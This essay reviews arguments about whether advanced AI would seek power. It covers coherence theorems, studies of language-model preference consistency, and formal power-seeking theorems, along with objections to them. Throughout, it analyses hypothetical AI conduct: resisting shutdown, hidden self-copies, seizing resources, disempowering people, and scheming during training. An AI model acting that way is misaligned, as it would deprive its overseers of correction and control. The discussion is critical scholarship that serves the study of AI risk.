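Bales's third premise, that the conclusion would help with prediction, fails if every possible behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that every behaviour does. In AI Impacts' version of the argument, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, one takes whatever an agent did and writes a utility function that rates that history above every other. A robot that spins on the spot all day maximises a function that gives 1 to a day of exactly that spinning and 0 to anything else.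 Even the victim of the money pump maximises a function that gives 1 to losing £9 in nine swaps. Knowing that an agent maximises such a function is no reason to expect it to gather resources or resist being switched off.

Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that this argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important link between coherence and pursuing goals. The argument works because the utility function may refer to the whole history, so one way to supply the link is to restrict what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include only what the agent finally holds, and more money is better, then paying £9 to end up with the same item can't maximise any utility function. The theorem then rules out some behaviour, but anyone applying it has to show that the system cares only about what it finally holds and not, for example, about the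 trading itself.

Another answer appeals to simplicity. A utility function tailored to a random history has to be about as long as the history, so a short one that predicts many choices is informative. Ten items form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion patterns of choice. Only about 3.6 million fit a ranking without ties, so random choices would fit one roughly once in ten million tries. If a system's choices do fit, an observer can predict choices the system hasn't made yet.

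Grace (2021), replying to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which she defines as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is easier to defend than the claim that every capable system must be a maximiser, but other forces can outweigh this one. Theorists have meanwhile come to treat the stronger claim as an assumption. Tarsney, for example, builds a formal account of power-seeking on expected-utility maximisers, but calls this a substantive assumption and says he is sceptical of the argument from exploitation.

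### Do language models' choices fit a single ranking?

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent existing systems are. A "preference" here is only a pattern in what a model picks. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility score to every outcome.

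More capable models had fewer preference cycles. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples were cyclic, compared with the 25 per cent that random choices would produce. Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

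These results fit Omohundro's prediction, even though nobody had designed the systems as utility maximisers. But the models only stated preferences about imaginary outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they picked. On 900 pairs of questions, most from Quora, preference cycles were again rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67).

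Some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When Wang and colleagues left out the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60. On a set of professional tasks, the same kind of exclusion left 13 models and a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues consider the full figures more representative, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. A trader who controlled the order of the offers could exploit such a model. But a model can stop favouring the first option without its values becoming more settled, so the fall in cycles may overstate how much they have settled.

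A model's choices can also contain few cycles and still not follow a single ranking. If it picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, a single ranking with random noise implies that it will pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this stricter test to seven open-weight models. They asked the models which of two people a runaway car should kill, which joke was funnier, which city was bigger and which isotope had the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the choices departed from a single noisy ranking by more than chance would explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to save a male executive over a male athlete, an old woman over the executive, and the athlete over the old woman.

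Chawla and colleagues often predicted the choices better by assuming that a model switches between several rankings, each of which can be consistent. For example, a model that picks at random among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B for each question will choose A over B two times in three, and will choose B over C and C over A just as often. A money pump exploits this pattern. The effective number of rankings ranged from one to almost five. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, it was one for the car dilemmas and about three for the jokes. Describing some models' choices also took several rankings for city populations, where there is a right answer, so part of the inconsistency may come from gaps in knowledge rather than competing values.

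In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then worked out which penalties for each kind of mistake would best explain the decisions. If deferring isn't an option, for instance, a doctor who considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose it whenever its probability is above 10 per cent.

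The models' decisions substantially but imperfectly matched a single set of costs. But the models described those costs badly when asked, and had difficulty adopting different ones on request. This complicates Omohundro's account, in which a system writes down its goal before improving itself, because a system that misdescribes its goal could write down the wrong one.

### Do models work for what they rank highly?

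Omohundro's agent also acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven AI models do the same. They first measured the models' preferences over outcomes such as policies and lives saved in different countries. The rankings they fitted predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

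A panel of AI judges, who weren't told which outcome each piece of work was for, preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the models were directly asked for more effort. The models also responded to some consequences. Work that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5 per cent of its comparisons with work that had no sponsor.

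So a model can have a coherent ranking without treating it as a reason to try harder. The test has limits, because a model may not believe that the sponsor exists, or may already be doing about as well as it can without explicit encouragement. But it shows why even an excellent fit to a utility function isn't enough to infer that a model is the kind of agent Omohundro described.

### Coherence on longer tasks

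In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how consistently models fail. They asked models the same question many times and split the error into bias, where a model leans towards the same wrong answer, and variance, where its answers scatter. They measured incoherence as variance's share of total error. Suppose a small model has an error of 50, of which 30 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance. The larger model is more incoherent, at 80 per cent compared with 60, even though its answers scatter less.

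Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. When the researchers split the answers to each science question by length, the longer answers were more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the pattern probably isn't just due to harder questions taking longer.

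Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though those results were very noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

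Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But most of their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think the training had rewarded the wrong thing. They warn that where training does reward the wrong thing, bias (consistent error) could dominate as models improve.

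Giving scattered answers is also different from having circular preferences. Even a perfect expected-utility maximiser might guess differently each time it faced a question it couldn't answer. So answers can become more scattered as tasks get longer, even though more capable systems show fewer cycles in simple choices.

Designers can reduce the scatter by averaging several answers to the same question. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is much harder for a system that acts in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

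## What do the theorems on power-seeking prove?

An agent can maximise expected utility and still let people switch it off, if its utility function ranks being off high enough. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that most goals would give an agent reason to stay on, but neither defined "most". Several theorists have since tried to make the claim precise enough to prove. They usually take an ideal agent with an unknown goal and work out which choice would be best for the largest share of the goals it might have.

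### Rewards, discounting and power

The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from numerical rewards. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action takes the agent from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action.

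A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as its reward for each step it spends there. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward.

Suppose a machine can either shut down for good or stay on and enter a corridor, where it picks room A or room B and stays there for good. Suppose also that shutting down takes as long as reaching a room, and that the machine gets no reward on the way.

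Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

power of s = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

Here V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward at s. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the better room gives a reward of 0.8 per step, the total from the corridor is 7.2 after subtracting R(s), and multiplying by one ninth gives 0.8 again.

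Now suppose the reward for each final state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A machine that is off gets the reward for being off, which averages 1/2. A machine in the corridor gets the larger of two such rewards, which averages 2/3, so the corridor has more power.

### Counting permutations

These figures depend on which goals the agent might have. If its only possible goal were to be off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid picking one distribution of goals by counting the ways to rearrange the rewards.

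Three different rewards, such as 9, 5 and 1, can be assigned to the off state, room A and room B in six ways. In four of these a room gets the 9, so staying on is best in 2/3 of cases and shutting down is best in the rest. The same is true of any three different numbers, so we don't need to know the distribution of rewards. We need only assume that ties never happen and that the rewards are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them between outcomes leaves the probabilities the same.

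With n rooms, the off state gets the top reward in one case out of n + 1, so staying on is best in n/(n + 1) of cases. That is 91 per cent for ten rooms and 99.9 per cent for a thousand.

The general proof works by swapping the rewards of the off state and room A. This turns any reward function that makes shutting down strictly best into one that makes staying on strictly best, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. So the functions that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour staying on. The same reasoning works whenever one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling the states could make the smaller set part of the larger.

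In the theorem, "most" means only that at least as many permutations favour an option as oppose it, which allows an even split. When the larger set has an extra useful option, Turner and colleagues prove that the opposite claim is false. The figure of 2/3 comes from counting this small case directly.

For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, only where they end up matters. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend not to settle permanently in any given state. A robot might well cross the middle of a room, but most reward functions don't favour standing there forever. An agent can't leave the off state, so if it tends not to end up there, it must tend not to enter it. In Pac-Man, if moving left means death and other moves keep thousands of possibilities open, most reward functions favour the other moves, even though hardly any of those functions resemble the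 game's own scoring.

Even on this definition, the choice that brings more power isn't always the best one. In one of their environments, the agent can reach three final states by going north, but only two of them by going north-east. With random rewards, north has a power of 3/4 and north-east 2/3. But north is the longer route to the two states that both directions lead to, so it is the best move only when the third state has the highest reward, which happens one time in three.

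Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had already modelled resources directly, without counting goals. It divides the universe into regions. The agent acts in each region separately and can use resources from one region in another. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states.

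Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live. If it can collect resources there without a lasting loss, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy collects some of them. The result also holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as the region's state affects its utility by less than the resources would add elsewhere. Say the agent can get 100 units of utility elsewhere without the region's resources and 110 with them. If the state of the region can change its utility by at most 5, it will collect resources there. If the state of the region can change its utility by as much as 15, the theorem doesn't apply.

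This claim applies to every agent with a certain kind of goal, so it needs no assumption about how common such goals are. But it guarantees only that the agent takes at least one action that yields resources, which could be as small as putting up a single solar panel.

The more alarming behaviour comes from a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit destroys the bit and gives the agent a unit of energy, which it can spend to turn a 0 into a 1. As long as the other regions start with enough 0s, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it leaves at most one 0. It leaves no region alone, because it nearly always has a use for another unit of energy.

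Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect advanced AI to trade with humans or ignore them. Their agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking things by force. They also doubt that it would leave Earth alone just because space holds more energy, since it could use both. It would leave Earth alone only if taking Earth's resources used up more than they were worth. This seems right for their agent, but they assume from the start that it always wants more resources and doesn't care about people.

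### Four meanings of "more power"

Tarsney wanted a result that assumed less about the agent's goals and surroundings. He represents the future as a decision tree that branches wherever the agent chooses or chance intervenes. Each position in the tree gives the agent access to a set of lotteries over final outcomes. Roughly, the agent has more power in a position that offers a wider range of them.

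He then considers a "random agent", an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, it doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions, and it gives no probability to complete indifference. A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose more of it as less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose more, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to. In each case, this must be true for every distribution that meets the conditions.

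| Position X gives more power than position Y if… | Convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | strict |
| every lottery that Y offers lies strictly inside the range that X offers | absolute |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others, once we relabel the outcomes | weak |
| every lottery that Y offers lies strictly inside X's range, once we relabel the outcomes | strict |

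A lottery lies strictly inside a range if the agent could shift the lottery's probabilities slightly in any direction and stay within the range. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others can always improve on such a lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This is why practically every random agent wants the second kind of power in the table, and would even accept a small enough risk of disaster to get it.

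Tarsney thinks survival usually fits one of the first two rows, because a dead agent gets a single lottery, which a living one could roughly match by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can ignore it. But nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities, so the first two rows will rarely apply exactly.

Relabelling outcomes covers more cases but gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose one position gives a fixed lottery over three outcomes, with chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes in the fixed lottery turns it into the first lottery in the choice, so after relabelling, the second position offers everything the first does and more. Yet any agent that likes the first outcome better than the second prefers the original fixed lottery,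 and half of all random agents do like it better.

The machine with the off switch also belongs in the third row. It cannot reach the off state from the corridor, but after relabelling, that state matches one of the results it can reach. Tarsney's general result therefore guarantees only that a random machine is at least as likely to stay on as to shut down. The higher figure of 2/3 comes from the details of the example.

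### Why no complete ranking can predict every choice

All four of these definitions leave some pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no single score for power can both rank every position and always predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent can be in one of two positions. In the *veto* position, it rules out one outcome, and the other two each have probability 1/2. In the *boost* position, it picks a favourite, which then has probability 3/5, and the other two each have probability 1/5.

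An easily pleased agent assigns a utility of 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third. The veto lets it rule out the third, for an expected utility of 1. The boost gives it an expected utility of only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it chooses the veto.

A hard-to-please agent assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others. Its expected utility is 1/2 with the veto and 3/5 with the boost, so it chooses the boost.

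Tarsney's conditions require a population to be symmetrical and to give every sort of utility function some chance, but that chance can be as small as we like. They therefore permit one population in which nearly everyone chooses the veto and another in which nearly everyone chooses the boost. We can keep both symmetrical by choosing at random which outcome is the odd one out. Any score fails for at least one of these populations, because ranking the veto higher is wrong for the second, ranking the boost higher is wrong for the first, and ranking them equal is wrong for both.

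The question can be answered with more information about the goals. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has 1 and the middle one has m, then the veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost (3 + m)/5, so the agent prefers the veto exactly when m is more than 1/3. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly random, the agent prefers the veto with probability 2/3. But that prediction requires an assumption about the goals, which the general argument was supposed to avoid.

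Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception, because no position can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, because slightly changing the probabilities of the outcomes changes expected utility only slightly. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

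Even then, an agent's choice depends on its alternatives. Suppose both agents can try to seize absolute power, and failure is worth 0. The agent that is hard to please already has the boost, worth 3/5, so it tries only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. The easily pleased agent has the veto and already gets 1, so it has no reason to take the risk.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random desires, then asks what Bostrom's thesis would predict about her. Each way the world might go gets a random score for how well it satisfies her desires. The scores are independent of one another, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it.

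Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two actions. This is consistent with the result for the off switch. The machine has three complete plans: shut down, stay on and take room A, or stay on and take room B. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. Staying on is best 2/3 of the time only because two of the three plans begin that way.

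Gallow also allows Sia to care about how an outcome comes about. For example, an agent that loves calculating digits of π might not want to stop calculating to turn people into computers. Gallow says that both Turner and colleagues and Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe outcomes too coarsely to include such preferences.

Three biases remain. One is that Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, if her scores follow a bell curve. Averaging over many possible outcomes pulls an action's expected utility towards the middle, so a predictable action is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. Gallow sees no general link between this bias and seeking resources. Improving her own mind might even make Sia's future harder to predict.

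She is also more likely to choose actions that lead to more choices later. If she is offered a different prize each day for ten days and must take exactly one, nine of her ten plans begin with waiting. This isn't a preference for survival, because it can also lead her to risk death. Suppose she can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of death, and faces the same choice after each round she survives, up to a limit of ten rounds. She has eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, she plays the first round about 91 per cent of the time.

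The remaining bias favours keeping her desires. Suppose that she will choose prize *a* if she changes them, and can choose between *a* and *b* if she keeps them. Two of the three possible results begin with keeping her desires. If the scores of the three results have the same distribution, she keeps her desires 2/3 of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the off switch. The calculation uses her present desires to score every result, an assumption that *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes.

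Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but gives only weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default. An action can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely. If someone asks you for a number between one and a billion, you are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but you probably won't say either.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

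Thorstad objects that Turner's theorems concern shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs a claim about disempowering humanity. An agent might want to stay on to save the whales, and in Turner's sense it would gain power by putting itself in a better position to save them. Proving that an agent avoids shutdown answers the objection that we could simply switch off a dangerous AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would want to do anything dangerous.

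*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) uses the theorems to answer the suggestion that we could just turn a bad AI off. It also predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world, but the theorems establish much less than that.

A defender can try to fill the gap by arguing that if people control the off switch, an agent that needs to stay on has a reason to take it from them and, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result, a reason to collect useful resources. But the agent might have easier ways to protect itself. It could make a hidden copy, or be so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. Permanently disempowering humanity might even leave it with fewer options because, as Gallow points out, there would be fewer other agents to interact with.

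More power for an AI doesn't always mean less for people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way. So the defender also needs to show that the AI's goal conflicts with ours and that overpowering us would be its best way to deal with the conflict.

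### The Dreamland objection

In his other objection, Thorstad uses the theorem to reach the opposite result. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that are each a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside it, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

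Suppose Dreamland in the two-room example has eight states and the agent can settle in any of them. Eight of the ten final states are now in Dreamland, so the agent goes there 80 per cent of the time. Earlier, with a single off state, it shut down only 33 per cent of the time.

Thorstad considers two replies that defenders could make, and sees a problem with each. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then we could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling AIs about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad finds this reply plausible, but thinks defenders who make it must give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

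I think a defender should choose the second reply and repair the count. An agent that wants paperclips in the outside world gets no paperclips from any of the eight ways of counting sheep. If it always gets the same reward for all eight, Dreamland counts as one outcome and the agent stays out of Dreamland 2/3 of the time, as before. But we have to apply the same rule to the rooms. If the agent is also indifferent between rooms A and B, only two outcomes remain and the figure falls to 1/2.

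The defender can still argue that the outside world offers many more differences worth caring about than a closed room does. That is plausible for goals about the outside world, and developers may prefer agents with such goals because customers won't pay much for an agent that ignores the outside world. But the argument now depends on which goals the agent is likely to have, and whether trained goals resemble random ones is a further question.

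### The agent and the world in the models

Turner's main theorems concern an optimal agent that can see the whole state of its environment. The ranking of options by power can reverse for an agent with ordinary limits. Turner and colleagues describe an environment that in effect has two doors. The left door leads to two rooms, and the right door leads to a lock with an astronomical number of codes. Two of the codes each open a different special room, and all the others open the same ordinary room. An optimal agent can reach three rooms on the right and two on the left, but an agent that can't find the special codes can reach only one on the right. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second definition of power, based on the best policy the agent actually knows, which makes power depend on the agent's abilities as well as its surroundings.

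In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extend the results to agents that are not optimal. A decision procedure is retargetable, roughly, if changing some setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. One example, which doesn't maximise anything, has six settings and picks one option on the first and another on the other five. A "stubborn" procedure that makes the same choice on every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In his dissertation, Turner adds that a larger share of settings leads to seeking power when more power is at stake. These shares count every setting equally, but a developer who can choose the setting has no reason to pick it at random.

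The result also depends on when rewards arrive and how heavily the agent discounts later ones. The off-switch example assumed that all three outcomes arrive together. If the corridor instead gives a random reward of its own, and the machine maximizes only the reward at its next step, it compares the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor, and stays on only half the time. Some of Turner's results hold at every discount rate, but they require the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one. Irregular randomness in the environment can prevent such a match. The results about average reward apply to more environments, but only to agents that don't discount future rewards.

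Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent that stands outside the universe it acts on, so nothing there can destroy it unless someone adds a special rule. Neither their model nor Tarsney's limits the agent's ability to work out the best plan. Tarsney also leaves aside the possibility that an agent dislikes power-seeking itself. If agents can dislike it strongly, no kind of power can attract every agent. He suspects that allowing for this dislike would make little difference to the weaker claims, because an agent with unknown preferences is as likely to be drawn to power as to dislike it.

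Finally, the theorem about shutdown assumes that the agent can never leave the off state. It therefore gives no reason to expect a machine to avoid being paused each night if its operators restart it each morning. The machine may still have a reason to resist if it would lose valuable time during the pause, or if it expects the operators to change its goals before restarting it.

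## Do claims about most possible goals hold for systems produced by training?

The theorems on power-seeking give the same weight to every way of rearranging a goal's rewards, but training does not. Developers choose the data and the rewards, an algorithm adjusts the system until it does well on them, and the developers discard results they don't like. So a claim about most possible goals carries over to trained systems only if training is about as likely to produce a bad goal as a random draw would be.

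### Intelligence and goals in the systems people build

Goertzel raised an early version of this objection in his dialogue with Muehlhauser. His Interdependency Thesis is that intelligence and final goals are correlated in practice. Suppose one in ten simple programs has a goal as pointless as listing the digits of π, but only one in a million superintelligences does. Someone building a superintelligence could then mostly ignore the possibility that it would have such a goal.

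Goertzel expected such a correlation because calculating π doesn't need a superintelligence. He thought that if somebody built one for that purpose and connected it to the real world, its original goal would very likely be replaced by a "less idiotic" one. Muehlhauser didn't see why the system would change its goal when it had an instrumental reason to keep it. A reader of the dialogue added that many people happily spend their lives on the mathematics of π, so intelligence doesn't seem to make the subject unbearable.

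A better reason to expect a correlation between capability and goals is that a system trained on human writing learns its skills and its values from the same text. Training could therefore link the two even if thinking harder never improved anyone's goals. This reason wouldn't apply to a machine that learned only from chess games. A correlation could also be bad news, since the training that makes a system most capable might also give it worse goals.

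### What an agent would do with different values

Thorstad objects to the step in Turner's proofs that counts how many ways of rearranging the rewards of different outcomes would lead an agent to act in a given way. He imagines an agent that values being shut down at 3 and no other state at more than 2. Most rearrangements of these values would make the agent stay on, but it shuts down because it acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, for example if its developers had trained it in a slightly different environment.

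Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives someone who would rather rob her, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, and helping has the highest value in only six of them. But a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one.

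Thorstad thinks a superintelligence could likewise reliably work out that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data and its ability to learn morality were imperfect.

The old lady is a favourable example, though. People get feedback about stealing and hurting others throughout childhood, so it is no surprise that their values on these subjects are settled. Worries about AI mostly concern choices unlike any in the system's training.

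### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the theorems to such choices. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, represented by a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. Many reward functions would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. They call the set of these functions the training-compatible goal set.

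Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far end during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and it can't reach any state it visited in training. Training hasn't constrained the rewards of the states it can reach, so we can rearrange those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training data.

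The rest of the proof swaps rewards, much as it did for the off switch. If there are n states that the agent can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data favour staying on.

Unlike Turner and colleagues, Krakovna and Kramar let the agent collect the reward for shutting down only once, while it can collect a room's reward at every step it spends there. If the machine with two rooms has a discount rate of 0.9, passes through the corridor on its first step and is in a room from the second step on, the room's discounted rewards add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 times its reward for a single step. If the corridor gives no reward and the other rewards are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, shutting down is best for only one goal in 243, compared with one in three when the machine collects a reward for being off at every step.

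The direction of this effect depends on another of their assumptions, that no reward is negative. If the machine instead loses 1 for being off and 1 for each step in a room, it loses 1 in total by shutting down and 9 by staying in a room, so it shuts down.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for work on how likely they are to hold. Tarsney argues that results which depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to a thesis as broad as Bostrom's. The most important assumption here is that training picks the agent's goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set, and Thorstad objects that it doesn't.

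### The parallel with overfitting

We can use neural networks to test whether training behaves like a random draw. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that it does not. The paper responds to a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith argued that a schemer can have any of a very wide range of goals and still get high reward, while a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific ones. By this argument, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

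Belrose and Pope construct the same argument about overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by this argument we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

One example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 sums. The network is trained on 992 of the pairs. A function picked at random from all those that get these 992 right would answer about 5,000 of the remaining problems correctly, or one in 20,000. But networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

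Networks can overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some to do badly on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on test data, where guessing would give 50. A network trained in the ordinary way also fitted the training data perfectly, but scored 98.5 per cent on the test data. The bad networks often had weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) close to those of the good one, yet ordinary training didn't produce them. Counting functions would also lead us to expect wider networks to generalise worse, because they can represent more bad functions, but in practice they usually generalise better.

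Krakovna and Kramar's proof allows any arrangement of rewards over unvisited states. The overfitting argument fails at the same step, where it allows any answers to unseen sums. Their theorem is still correct because they state the assumption, but n/(n + 1) is probably a poor estimate of how often real trained agents would avoid shutdown.

Training can still produce a goal that its developers didn't want. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end, which was the wrong goal but not an arbitrary one. It seems to have been one of only a few simple goals that training could plausibly have produced.

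Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a looser version of the argument more compelling. In this version, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that many machine learning researchers once felt the same way about overfitting and were wrong. That is a good reason not to be confident in the looser argument. But researchers settled the question about overfitting by testing networks on new examples, and it is much less clear what test would settle the question about scheming.

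### Which things to count

Some readers replied that Belrose and Pope had refuted an argument that counts functions, when they should have addressed one that counts settings of a network's weights. Training selects a function only indirectly, by setting the weights, and many different settings can produce the same function.

Suppose a program is 20 bits long. A simple rule that needs 10 bits leaves the other 10 free, and each of the 1,024 ways to fill them gives a program that follows the rule. A complicated rule that needs 18 bits leaves only 2 free, so only 4 programs follow it. The two rules are equally common if we count rules, but the simple one is 256 times as common if we count programs. Counting programs would lead us to expect that networks will tend to learn simple patterns that carry over to new examples, which is roughly what they do.

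The overfitting example refutes only the counting arguments that count functions and treat them all as equally likely. Someone who counts programs or weights still has to show that more of them lead to bad goals than to good ones. This is much harder, because nobody has a precise account of which functions are simple for a large network. Belrose and Pope point out that "simple" is ambiguous, since the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

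*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. In the puzzle, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and the task is to find the chance that a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle.

- If we choose the two ends of the chord at random, it is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, it is 1/2.
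- If we choose the midpoint of the chord at random from inside the circle, it is 1/4.

The question has no answer until somebody specifies how to choose the chord. The essay argues that the share of bad goals similarly depends on how we describe the space of goals, and that we can't tell which description is relevant without knowing how training selects systems.

A reader objected that this hardly helps, because friendly goals are a tiny share of the possible goals under almost any reasonable description of the space. To make them likely, we would have to put a lot of very specific information into the process. The essayist replied with an example from biology. Only a tiny share of the DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but it isn't very hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs.

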